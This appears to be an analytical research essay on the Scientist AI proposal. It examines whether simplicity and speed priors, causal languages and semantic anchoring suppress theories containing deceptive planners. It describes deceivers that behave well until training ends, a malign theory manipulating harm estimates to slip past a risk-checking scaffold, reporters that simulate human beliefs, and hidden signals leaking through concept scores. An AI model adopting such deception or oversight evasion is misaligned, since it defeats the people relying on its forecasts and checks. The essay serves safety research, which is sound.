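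Limiting depth, the number of steps on the longest path from an input to the output, fails in a different way. The University of Waterloo course notes *Boolean Circuits* show how to turn any truth table into a three-layer circuit. The first layer contains NOT gates, the second has one AND gate for each row where the output is true, and the third is a single OR gate. But n inputs may require 2^n AND gates, so a depth limit has no effect without a second limit.

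The second limit could cap the number of causes per variable. With two causes per variable and a depth of three, an output can depend on at most eight inputs, which would exclude most planners but also most other computations. Alternatively, the limit could allow any number of causes but forbid the circuit's size from growing faster than some power of the number of inputs. At any fixed depth, this rule would exclude some harmless counting, such as computing whether an odd number of gates along a river are open, once there are enough gates. It would still allow the planner in version two of the sluice gate, which takes only two steps from rain to action.

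A theory can get around a ban on prevention, which allows causes only to bring things about. The ban looks more promising because version two depends on it, but any formula can be rewritten so that negation applies only to its inputs. Chockler and colleagues note that this at most doubles the formula's length. A theory in ordinary language can then use "it is raining" and "it is not raining" as two separate statements, so it never needs a preventing cause.

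### Programs as causal models

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs and variables, but a program can handle inputs of any length and create variables as it runs. Thomas Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017) defines what it means to treat such a program as a causal model. The program changes the values of variables in an unlimited list. Intervening on a variable means holding its value fixed throughout the run and seeing what changes. X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X changes Y while every other variable is held fixed.

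One of Icard's examples is an exam that any number of students may attend. The program picks a number N and runs through the students from 1 to N, recording whether each brought a pencil and whether each is prepared. The number of students isn't fixed in advance, so the program can compute what would have happened if five more had come.

This freedom makes it hard to read the graph from the program. Icard proves that no procedure can always determine whether one variable directly causes another. A search through possible interventions will eventually find an influence if there is one, but may never end if there is none. The proof uses a program that runs another program on X and writes the result to Y. X causes Y unless the other program gives the same answer for every input, and no general method can determine whether it does.

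The Scientist AI's definition avoids this difficulty for any single variable, because a theory W must list the variable's causes and its table is finite. The difficulty remains for questions about all variables at once, such as whether W ever makes a river forecast depend on somebody's wishes.

Icard also shows that a program's causal graph can have almost any pattern of arrows, as long as a computer can list them one by one. Programs with access to coin flips can produce every distribution that a computer can approximate from below, including those whose probabilities sum to less than one because the program sometimes never halts. Solomonoff's universal prior combines this same class of theories. A causal language this general is as expressive as the one in Christiano's argument, so choosing it excludes none of the theories that worried him.

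One objection is that most programs aren't proper causal models, and some do behave strangely under intervention. In another of Icard's examples, Bea and Cam would each help their neighbour Alf, but only if the other isn't already helping. If Alf were in trouble, each would check once, find the other not yet helping, and go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were already going, Cam would stay at home. A standard system of causal equations without explicit times cannot represent both outcomes, because if trouble alone sends both neighbours, fixing Bea's choice at what it would have been anyway cannot change Cam's.

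*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) identifies the programs that avoid such behaviour. These programs write each variable only once and produce a full set of values under every computable intervention. In them, fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, and influence always runs forward along a time order. The paper compares these programs with systems of equations over infinitely many variables, in which a single algorithm computes each variable from earlier ones and always finishes.

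Ibeling and Icard prove that the two classes are equivalent, meaning that every model in one has a counterpart in the other that gives the same result under every computable intervention. The equations become a program that loops through the variables, computing earlier ones first when needed. In the other direction, the equation for X comes from running the program with every other variable held fixed and seeing what it writes for X.

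Requiring causal models to have a time order and no loops still allows an enormous range of programs. Ibeling and Icard point out that these include feedforward neural networks and standard dynamic programming algorithms, the method behind the ten-day gate planner.

Requiring small tables as well does not exclude a planner if a theory can create variables. The Game of Life is a causal graph with small tables. Xu used it to show how a short program might give rise to intelligent beings. Its variables are statements such as "the cell in row 3, column 5 is on at tick 40". Each has nine causes, the same cell and its eight neighbours one tick earlier, and all the variables share one table of 512 rows. The graph is sparse and acyclic, and each node is easy to explain. Yet the Game of Life can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting pattern and enough cells and ticks. If Xu is right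 about the beings, they would exist in a graph that meets all these requirements.

If W can generate the cells' mechanisms from one short rule, Bengio and colleagues' definition admits this graph even without its provision for code of unrestricted length. Forbidding theories to create variables would keep the beings out, but it would also rule out reasoning about an unknown number of things. Ibeling and Icard give the example of a radar operator who sees several identical blips and doesn't know how many aircraft are causing them. A theory with a fixed list of variables has to set a maximum number of aircraft in advance.

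One compromise would let theories create variables up to some cap, which turns every program back into a circuit of limited size. The cap would have to be high enough for ordinary science. A weather simulation with a million grid cells and a thousand time steps has at least a billion variables, so a cap that allows it would also allow 20 million copies of the ten-day gate planner.

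## Whether preferring short theories makes agents improbable

A causal language broad enough for ordinary science can also express planners, so the Scientist AI has to rely on its prior to keep theory C's weight low. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives two reasons to expect the prior to do this, but adds that the threat needs more research.

First, an agent with goals would lengthen a theory's causal mechanisms. Adding ten bits of "agentic instructions" would divide the theory's prior weight by 1,024, and elaborate scheming would probably take far more than ten bits.

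The second is accuracy. The neural network that approximates the answers is always short of computation, so planning a takeover would leave it less for predicting the data. Its predictions would get worse, which would lower the theory's likelihood. The paper calls the combined effect a "double penalty".

### What the extra bits are added to

The length argument is based on comparing a theory with the same theory plus an agent. If someone adds to theory B a reasoner that repeats B's forecasts until the night of the storm, the result is longer than B, so the penalty applies.

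*How likely is a random AGI to be honest?* suggests when a malicious reasoner must have a simpler honest version. The malicious reasoner's computation includes the honest reasoning, so one could keep that part and cut the rest. If every step has its own adjustable parameter, as in a fully connected neural network, cutting steps also removes parameters. But one line of a program can run a billion times, so cutting steps may not shorten the program. To extract the honest forecast from a simulated universe, a program would have to specify where and when somebody in that universe works it out, which might take more bits than specifying the universe itself.

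*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* separates the two cases by comparing three programs that all perform well in training:

- The honest program stores a description of its task and carries it out.
- The fast deceiver stores the same description, a secret goal and a test for whether training is over, such as whether anyone has factored a particular very large number.
- The simple deceiver stores only its own simple goal. On every run it works out afresh that it is in training, what the trainers want and why it should comply for now.

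The fast deceiver is longer and slower than the honest program, so both penalties apply to it. The simple deceiver is also slower than the honest program but can be shorter, because a very simple goal may take fewer bits to describe than the task. Theory C, as Christiano imagined it, resembles the simple deceiver because its program contains only some physics and a starting state.

Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a general reason to take the simple deceiver seriously. Many short programs are powerful optimizers with very simple goals, and for a complex enough task the shortest successful program is probably one of them. Most simple goals are not what the designers wanted. Hubinger warns that this argument doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning.

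Bengio and colleagues make their own version of the length argument in the 2026 paper. They expect most causal mechanisms to lack the coordinated structure needed for a difficult, harmful plan, so mechanisms that have it should take up a small part of the space of models. This again assumes that a theory must state that structure explicitly. The rule of the Game of Life contains no coordination, yet if Xu is right, it can produce beings who coordinate. The length argument therefore applies to agents that someone has added to a good theory, but not to agents that develop inside a short one.

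### How length depends on the language

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes weighing theories by their description length "in some language". The choice of language can determine which of two theories is shorter.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) explains that a universal machine can imitate any other machine if its input begins with a description of that machine. A theory that takes L bits in one language therefore takes at most L + c bits in another, where c is the length of an interpreter for the first language written in the second. This c is the same for every theory.

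Enough data would outweigh any constant if the theories predicted differently, but B and C make the same predictions until the fateful night. Suppose an interpreter for either language, written in the other, takes 1,000 bits. The gap between the two theories can then change by up to 2,000 bits from one language to the other. Theory C could be ten bits longer than B in the first language and 1,990 bits shorter in the second, so a ten-bit margin is too small for the theorem to guarantee that B is shorter in both.

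We also can't settle the matter by measuring every theory. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that no procedure can always find the length of the shortest program for a given string. A search might find a malign theory of 300 bits, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

Natural language allows short descriptions of agents. The ten-day gate planner needed about 500 table rows when built from small mechanisms, but in English "plan" is a single word. If a language has 1,024 words with codes of equal length, each word takes ten bits, so the paper's ten bits would encode just one. With 65,536 words, each takes 16 bits, and "an operator who plans ahead opens the gate" takes 128. The sentence is short because the language already includes a definition of planning, which doesn't count toward a theory's length.

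Leaving such words out of the language would not help much. A world model that covers human affairs has to define people and plans at least once, and can then reuse the definitions. Theory B needs the same vocabulary to describe its sluice operator, so a language that required long descriptions of agents would also penalise a theory that may be true.

However, a language suited to human readers also removes some of theory C's advantage. In English, the five words "the gauge by the mill" can replace the long bridge rule that an ordinary theory needs in a universal programming language. Nobody has worked out whether English shortens ordinary theories by more than it shortens descriptions of agents.

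### How far a small weight can move an answer

Suppose theory C is ten bits longer than theory B and the two fit the data equally well. C then gets 1/1,025 of their combined weight. If B assigns a harm a probability of 0.2 and C assigns it zero, the mixture's estimate is 0.2 × 1,024/1,025, or about 0.1998, so a lie in C barely changes the estimate.

But the Predictor is meant to estimate the probability of a statement y given a context x, and x changes the weights too. A theory that makes x more probable gains weight for that query, just as it would if x were new data. If theory C makes x 1,000 times as probable as theory B does, the odds for C rise from 1/1,024 to 1,000/1,024, which gives C a weight of about 0.49 and lowers the estimate to about 0.10.

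In general, let k be the number of extra bits in the malign theory, D the probability it gives the data divided by the probability its rival gives them, and R the same ratio for the query's context. Then

odds for the malign theory = 2^(−k) × D × R.

If the honest theory gives the harm probability p and the malign one gives it zero, the mixture gives it p / (1 + odds). The table shows the results for k = 10, D = 1 and p = 0.2.

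| Context ratio R | Weight of the malign theory | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1998 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 19,456 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.0002 |

The context has to favour theory C by a factor of about 19,000, or a little over 14 bits, to lower the estimate from 0.2 to 0.01. That is well below the 30 to 40 bits that Xu thinks simulators could gain by concentrating on important decisions.

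Such a ratio is harder to get for events that people check. Suppose theory B predicts an evacuation decision on one night in 100,000, and theory C predicts one on one night in 100. When such a night arrives, C gains about ten bits on B. But over 1,000 nights without one, C loses more than 14 bits to B, because each night it gave a 1% chance to something that didn't happen.

The record cannot impose this penalty when nobody will check whether the context holds. For example, the town might ask what would happen if there were a hidden crack in the core of the dam. Theory B gives the crack a probability of 1 in 100,000 and theory C gives it 1 in 100, and no inspection ever tests either figure. Theory C can't give such a high probability to every situation people might ask about, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive situations sum to at most one. It could give 1 in 100 to at most 100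 of them, so its reasoner has to guess roughly what people will ask.

The number of malign theories also matters. A hundred of them, each ten bits longer than theory B and each containing an agent that wants the same figure to be low, would together have about 9% of the weight even without help from the context, and would lower the estimate from 0.2 to about 0.18. The factor of 1,024 in the paper's example limits the influence of a single theory, so the designers would still need to bound the number of malign theories and how strongly a query can favour them.

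### Penalties on computing time

Since theory C runs an entire universe to forecast one river, a prior could penalise running time as well as length.

Schmidhuber (2003) describes such a "speed prior" in *The New AI*. He reasons that if a machine with limited resources generates the data, data that take a long time to compute should be improbable. Under this prior, the outputs that no program can produce within t steps have a total probability of at most a constant divided by t.

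Filan and colleagues study a variant in which a program of L bits that runs for t steps has the weight 2^(−L)/t, so doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit of length. They also show that Schmidhuber's original is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to using 2^(−2L)/t. There, adding one bit reduces the weight as much as doubling the running time twice, which favors short, slow programs more than the variant does.

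Neither version penalises theory C much. Suppose theory B takes 500 bits, an invented figure, and theory C takes 128, which is Xu's estimate of 16 bytes. Under the variant, C could run for 2^372 (about 10^112) times as many steps as B before becoming less probable than B. Under Schmidhuber's original, the figure is about 10^224. The penalty is small for any plausible length of B because it grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Under the variant, running 10^30 times longer adds about 100 bits to the penalty.

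Filan and colleagues prove that a slow program eventually stops mattering if its running time grows faster, as the record lengthens, than that of some other program that produces the same record. A program that is slower by a fixed factor receives a fixed penalty in bits and continues to matter. Their variant also predicts well whenever a reasonably fast algorithm can estimate the true probabilities, but computing the prior itself takes doubly exponential time. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an earlier design with a speed prior, a defender expects the agent to need evidence before it considers slow models of the world, so the penalty delays slow theories without excluding them.

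In the Scientist AI, slow theories are at a disadvantage because the network underestimates how well they fit the data. This penalty could be much larger than a speed prior's, because it recurs with every observation. If planning lowers theory C's estimated fit by a thousandth of a bit per reading, the theory loses 35 bits a year on a gauge that reports every 15 minutes.

That pressure has two weaknesses. It penalizes only computation that interferes with predicting the data, so a reasoner that plans only on a few rare queries and otherwise copies theory B might lose very little. It also comes from limited computing power, so the exact posterior doesn't include it. According to the 2025 paper, the Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power because its answers approach that posterior, but as they do, this part of the double penalty disappears.

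A stricter time limit might work better. Christiano raised this possibility in *Open question*, which asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a goal-directed reasoner that predicts well only while it has a reason to. A time limit offers some hope because a deceiver has to spend time checking whether it is still in training, which an honest program doesn't need to do.

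*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* replies that the smallest circuit might itself be a learning algorithm. Suppose each task is to classify an image, given some examples. The quickest way to do many such tasks may be to search for a model that fits the examples and then run it. The search is fast, but the model it finds need not be fast or honest. Suppose the search produces a deceptive model on at least one task. Hubinger then merges all the tasks into one. The smallest circuit for the merged task must meet the same requirement as before, so it is the same circuit and is therefore deceptive.

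This proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task also has a smallest circuit that misbehaves. It does not show that any such collection exists, and most of the doubt concerns the proof's premises. One commenter notes that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property.

Another commenter doubts that the smallest circuit would search at all, arguing that engineers use machine learning because they can't write the solution down directly, but a direct solution would be faster if they could find one. Hubinger answers that with enough tasks, such as finding the minimum of any convex function, storing the solutions would take a larger circuit than computing them. The commenter accepts this about stored tables but still expects good direct rules to beat a general search, and neither has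 a proof. For the Scientist AI, the danger would arise if a fast theory of many rivers worked by running a small learning procedure on each river's records, since the time limit would apply to the procedure and not to the models it picked.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* is more hopeful. It argues that the simple deceiver is shorter but slower, because it has to rediscover its task on every run. Which program the prior favours depends on how it weighs bits against time. If the honest program uses 20 bits to store the task, and each doubling of running time counts as one bit, the deceiver still scores better unless rediscovery makes it more than about a million times slower. The essay therefore favours a stronger penalty on computation. Designers would allow a network very little computation per answer and raise the limit in small steps until it performed well, so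 that an honest program would succeed before the deceiver had time to. The argument rests on the intuition that storing a fact is usually more efficient than working it out again, and the essay calls this intuition vague.

Strong pressure for speed may also hurt accuracy. The same essay quotes Hubinger's objection that the fastest network that can fit its training data is roughly the smallest one that can, and that networks of that size often do especially badly on new data. A review of this literature, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, cautions that many of the arguments lack formal proofs.

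### Whether a posterior that contains a malicious agent is cautious

Bengio and colleagues also argue that if these penalties failed and a theory with a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, the system would become more careful. A posterior that models the agent and fits its effects should give a high probability to the harms the agent causes. The estimated risk of releasing an answer would then rise, and the scaffold would withhold it.

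This works for theory B. If the sluice operator secretly wants to flood the town, and the river's past behaviour supports that explanation, the theory predicts high water on the night of the storm and the estimate of harm goes up. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that if a hidden schemer is one reasonable reading of ambiguous evidence, that reading should add to the estimated risk. In both cases the agent is part of the world that the theory describes, and the forecast depends on what the agent does.

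In theory C, the reasoner's output is the forecast. When the Predictor needs the probability of a flood, theory C supplies the low figure that the reasoner writes. When the scaffold needs the probability that releasing this forecast will lead to deaths, theory C supplies another low figure from the same reasoner. A person who knew about the reasoner would expect a disaster, but the theory's probabilities don't reflect that. The reply would apply to a different theory, in which the reasoner's message is one event in the world and separate mechanisms determine the river's level and what happens to the town.

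Theory B can still make the scaffold cautious as long as it keeps enough weight. Suppose the chance that releasing the low forecast will lead to deaths is 0.2 under B and zero under theory C, and the scaffold withholds any answer whose estimated risk is 0.05 or more. When C has 49% of the weight, the estimate is about 0.10 and the town gets no forecast. The scaffold releases the low forecast only if C has more than three quarters of the weight. If C has a ten-bit handicap and the two theories fit the data equally well, the context would have to favour C by a factor of more than 3,072.

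The formal results in the 2026 paper don't settle whether theory C could get that far. One shows that, with enough computing power, the guarded system becomes as safe as the exact posterior would be, but it assumes that the posterior's risk estimates are good enough to keep harm below the chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues also judge whether a Predictor is dangerous by the probability of harm under the posterior, so if theory C dominated the posterior, a system that repeated that theory's low forecasts of harm could count as safe. They acknowledge that their theorems leave open whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

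## Whether the words in a theory mean what readers take them to mean

If the prior leaves theory C with too much weight, someone reading the theories might still find the agent in it. This works only if each variable stands for what its name describes.

Suppose a theory of the river has three statements: "heavy rain fell in the hills yesterday", "the soil in the hills is saturated" and "the gauge reads above three metres". Nobody measures the soil. In the theory, saturated soil is 90% likely after heavy rain and 20% likely otherwise. A reading above three metres is 80% likely if the soil is saturated and 10% likely if it isn't. After heavy rain, the chance of a reading above three metres is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

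This arithmetic does not depend on the word "soil". The variable could instead track whether the sluice operator has gone home, if heavy rain makes that more likely and an unattended gate lets the river rise. With the same four numbers, the theory would make the same predictions, so no record of rain and gauge readings could show which of the two the variable stood for. Training on prediction therefore tests a variable's role in the computation but not its name. A moisture probe in the hills would show which it was, because its readings would follow the soil and not the operator.

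In the Scientist AI, a variable's name does affect the computation. Bengio explains that each variable gets its meaning from a piece of text, rather than from examples of its values as in a classical probabilistic model. The Predictor takes that text as input and can draw on everything it has learned from the same words elsewhere. It remains uncertain whether training makes the Predictor use the words as people do.

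### The latent-knowledge problem

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how training could fail to do this. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a plan and forecasts what the camera will show next. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the footage looks normal. To forecast that footage, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, but people who watch the forecast won't see it. The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state.

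Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables that depend on one another with certain probabilities. People still can't read the predictor's network, because its variables need not match theirs. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space. That translation is easy, but others may not be, because the best predictive network might have no variables for diamonds or robbers.

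The designers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on them. A "direct translator" reports the contents of the predictor's variables in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool people, and the training data contain no such cases. If the people who label the data make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

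Christiano and colleagues try a series of remedies and look for a counterexample to each. In one remedy, a person plans the tampering and then labels the result, because that person knows what really happened. But a simulator that applied human concepts more thoroughly than most people do could work out the plan. The simulator would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands.

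Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while the translation gets longer as the predictor's network grows, so the simulator may eventually be simpler. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

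The same ambiguity can affect a single sentence in the Scientist AI. The Predictor's number for "the gate stayed shut last night" might be the probability that the gate stayed shut, or the probability that a well-informed person would conclude this from the records. Contextualization separates a fact from somebody's claim about it, but not from a conclusion that people would draw and nobody has written down.

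### Models that predict through named concepts

Researchers have measured a gap in real networks similar to the one in the diamond vault thought experiment. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built networks that have to predict through concepts chosen by people. One part, g, converts an input x into a value for each concept, and another, f, computes the answer from those values alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct the bone spur value and get a new answer.

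Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts and on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 true-or-false concepts such as wing colour. They tried training g and f separately, in sequence and jointly. The joint version got only about 3% of the bird concept values wrong and misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, the joint version was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Across the two datasets, using readable variables seemed to reduce accuracy very little.

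Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept values can carry more information than the concepts' names suggest. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so they should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two concept scores told them apart with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

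The scores were probabilities, which varied slightly from image to image even though the right answer never changed, and the variation reflected the overall shape of the digit. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". Mahinpei and colleagues had finished training the concept network before they introduced the task, so the leakage did not come from any pressure to help with the task.

A missing concept makes the problem worse. In another experiment, a network had to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had named concepts for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how often such a network ranks a random case where the answer is yes above a random case where it is no. The true values of the two concepts gave a score of 0.875, but the network scored 0.999 because training had packed information about the third number into those concepts.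 An extra, unnamed variable did not reliably capture the third number instead.

Rounding each score to true or false reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and used the side of each boundary an image fell on as a meaningless concept for predicting whether the digit was even.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from true-or-false values | Accuracy from probability scores |
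|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

### What the bird concepts measure

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had recorded for each of the bird photographs. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is above 70%. The annotations are noisy, with one annotator per photograph, and a network may pick up differences in the strength of evidence that true-or-false labels omit. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a rough reference rather than a ceiling, but the gap is large.

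The training labels explain part of the gap. Koh and colleagues had reduced noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", even one photographed with its wings out of sight. These labels match what the annotators saw in about 82% of cases. A network that perfectly reproduced the annotators' observations would therefore match only about 82% of the labels, but the 2020 models matched about 97%. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a network has to recognise the species and fill in its typical features to do this.

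When a network was restricted to computing each concept from a small patch of the image, a separate classifier's accuracy at identifying bird species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the network often used the bird's head as evidence for concepts about its wings or tail. In another design, covering the body part that a concept described barely changed the concept's score. So a score for "brown wing" can be right nearly every time without depending on the wing.

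*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measuring leakage by comparing how much a predicted concept reveals about the final answer with how much the concept's true value reveals. On this measure, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a design that gives each concept a richer internal representation, and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A fourth design scored 0.002, but this was because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the answer.

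Penalties during training help somewhat. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty that cut leakage by about 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145, and roughly halved the error in the concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises concepts for retaining information about the input while preserving what they reveal about the answer. It reports much less leakage across six kinds of model and three image datasets. It also finds that leakage harms how well models use concepts far more than how well they detect them, so checking each concept's accuracy can miss the problem.

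### What carries over to true-or-false statements

The Scientist AI's slower mode is better protected in one respect, because it samples a truth value for each statement that the Explainer proposes. Suppose the Predictor gives "the gate stayed shut" a probability of 0.401 where 0.400 would be correct, and the extra 0.001 carries a hidden signal. A network that receives the number itself could give a completely different answer because of that signal. If later steps receive only sampled truth values, the extra 0.001 can change the average answer by at most 0.001.

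But a group of true-or-false values can still encode something that none of them describes alone. Eight values have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own. This is often harmless. For example, wet soil, full ditches and a flooded cellar together suggest a storm, even though none of the three values is labelled as one. However, a reader who sees only the list may not know which consideration the answer depends on.

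The Predictor can also bypass the statements, because it estimates the answer from the query's context as well as from a given set of truth values. It needs the context because rain can raise the river whatever the gate does, but this also lets it base its answer mostly on the context and only a little on the statements.

A concept bottleneck also has a fixed list of concepts, so training tends to pack missing information into those concepts. The Explainer has less need to do this because it can always propose another statement in plain words. But Koh and colleagues had a label for every concept in the training data, and most of the Scientist AI's unobserved statements will have none. If even labelled wing concepts can come to depend on the head, the lack of labels is a serious handicap.

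### Semantic anchoring

Bengio and colleagues answer that a statement's relations to other statements can fix its meaning without labels, which they call semantic anchoring. The sentence "the soil in the hills is saturated" appears both as an unobserved fact and as the content of people's claims, and a network compresses its data best by using one representation for both. That representation must also fit paraphrases, translations, moisture readings, claims by different people, and statements that follow from the sentence or contradict it. A hidden meaning would fit some of these records badly, and the theory would need extra bits to describe it.

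They also expect facts to be central to the theories that dominate the posterior. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that fact can explain what many laboratories report about it, whereas a theory made only of claims would have to explain each report separately. Facts about the same thing must also agree with one another, but two people can make contradictory claims about it.

The strength of this pressure depends on how many times the hidden meaning and the ordinary one disagree in the data. Suppose a million records bear on whether soil is wet, the two meanings disagree in 1% of them, and each disagreement adds a penalty of a tenth of a bit. The total penalty for the hidden meaning is then 1,000 bits, which is overwhelming. For a newly coined term with 100 records, the same rate of disagreement gives a total penalty of a tenth of a bit.

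More data of the same kind won't always help. In the bird photographs, a species' head and its wing label always went together, so a million more photographs labelled the same way would not have taught the network to use the wing. It needed photographs in which the head didn't predict the wing label. By the same reasoning, a common word can have a weak anchor if its ordinary meaning and some other meaning coincide throughout the data.

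A meaning that differs from the usual one only in situations outside the data adds no bits per record, but specifying the exception still takes bits. At 16 bits a word, "except when nobody will check" adds 80 bits without improving any prediction, so the prior strongly disfavours it. The anchoring argument is therefore strong against arbitrary exceptions. The human simulator is a harder case because its meaning, "what a well-informed person would conclude", is a single general rule. The true meaning requires a translation from the system's own concepts, and Christiano and colleagues argue that this translation could take more bits than the rule.

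The simulator would also fit most of the surrounding statements, because people usually reach the same conclusion from a paraphrase or a translation, and a well-informed person rarely believes both a statement and its negation. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising inconsistent answers and concluded that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever checks people can apply. They call their argument far from watertight and think that some consistency check might still make honest answers much easier to compute.

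Measurements are a stronger test when they contradict what people believed. If everyone in town thought the gate was shut but a sensor showed it was open, the sensor reading counts against a Predictor that reports people's beliefs. For many statements, no such measurement exists. Bengio and colleagues class people's thoughts, beliefs and intentions as unobservable, so "the operator wants to keep the cellar dry" gets its meaning entirely from what people say and do. A reader trying to find an agent in a theory would look for statements of this kind.

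### Uncertainty about meaning

Bengio and colleagues accept that anchoring may be weak in places. By their definition, an accurate Predictor must treat the intended reading of a statement as possible unless the data logically rule it out. Uncertainty about meaning should then make the system cautious.

The statement "the dam is sound" might mean that the dam will hold, or only that it passed its last inspection. Suppose the probability of a disaster is 0.01 on the first reading and 0.3 on the second, and the Predictor gives the readings weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The estimated risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.097, so a scaffold with a limit of 0.05 would withhold the answer. If the Predictor had used only the first reading, the estimate would have been 0.01 and the scaffold would have released the answer.

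This protection works only if the Predictor continues to treat both readings as possible. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, given enough data and computation. They cite the language skills of existing models as support, but add that these skills do not guarantee that a statement about an unobserved fact has its intended meaning. They also argue that isolated misreadings matter little, because serious harm would require many misreadings that all favour the same outcome. They expect training to produce such a pattern very rarely. However, a human simulator might produce this pattern without any goal of its own, because it would report "safe" whenever a situation looks safe to people.

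### Proposed tests

Bengio and colleagues describe their claims about meaning as premises that need testing in a working system, and they suggest several experiments:

- **Fact and claim.** Ask whether the gate stayed shut and, separately, whether the owner would say so. The answers should differ when the owner has a reason to lie.
- **Rewording.** Paraphrase or translate a statement and check that its probability stays the same.
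- **Logic.** The probabilities of "the gate stayed shut" and "the gate did not stay shut" should sum to one, and a river above 3.1 metres should never be more likely than one above three.
- **Unfamiliar subjects.** Repeat the checks on kinds of statement that the training data contain mostly as claims.

They would also read samples of the Explainer's statements to see whether facts play the central part expected from the argument. In the talk, Bengio suggested checking that the words' meanings match those an ordinary language model would give. This could catch a word drifting from common usage, but it would be poor at detecting a human simulator, because ordinary language models learn from what people write.

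A human simulator could also pass the tests of rewording and logic, and even the comparison of fact and claim, since a well-informed person knows that owners sometimes lie. Measurements held out of the training data would reveal more, especially in cases where informed people were confident and wrong. The bird experiments suggest another test, which is to remove the evidence that should matter and see whether the answer changes. If the probability of "the soil in the hills is saturated" stays the same without the moisture readings but changes without the sluice operator's timetable, the variable is probably not about soil.

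## Testing a readable theory for agents

Even if every statement in a theory has the meaning it appears to have, someone still has to find any agent the theory contains. This can be hard because, in a planner like the one that sets the sluice gate, each statement is ordinary and the planning comes from how the statements connect. One approach is to ask people whether the theory as a whole is believable. Another is to run experiments on the theory to see whether any part of it responds as an agent would.

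### Replacing length with human judgement

Christiano proposed the first approach, "learning the prior", in 2020. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, one worry behind it was that a neural network might come to contain an optimiser that predicts well only while bad predictions are penalised. Christiano attributes this risk to a prior that doesn't match what people believe, and proposes weighting each theory by how plausible people find it instead of by its length.

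*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains the procedure with photographs of dogs. Labellers who are familiar with dogs but don't know all the breeds have one set of photographs labelled by breed, in which every husky is standing on snow. They need to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first set could learn that many white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky". That rule fits the first set as well as the rule that a husky is a big fluffy dog resembling a wolf, but people can still choose between the two because almost nobody would believe the rule about white pixels.

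A theory here is a written set of labelling instructions, z. The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible different instructions are, and a network learns to predict their judgements.
2. People look at a photograph x, assume that the instructions are correct, and say how likely each breed y is. A second network learns to predict these answers.
3. A search uses both networks to find the instructions that maximise log prior(z) + Σ log p(y | x, z), where the sum runs over the labelled photographs. As the search moves on to new instructions, people judge some of those too, and the networks train again.
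4. People use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a third network learns from them to label the rest.

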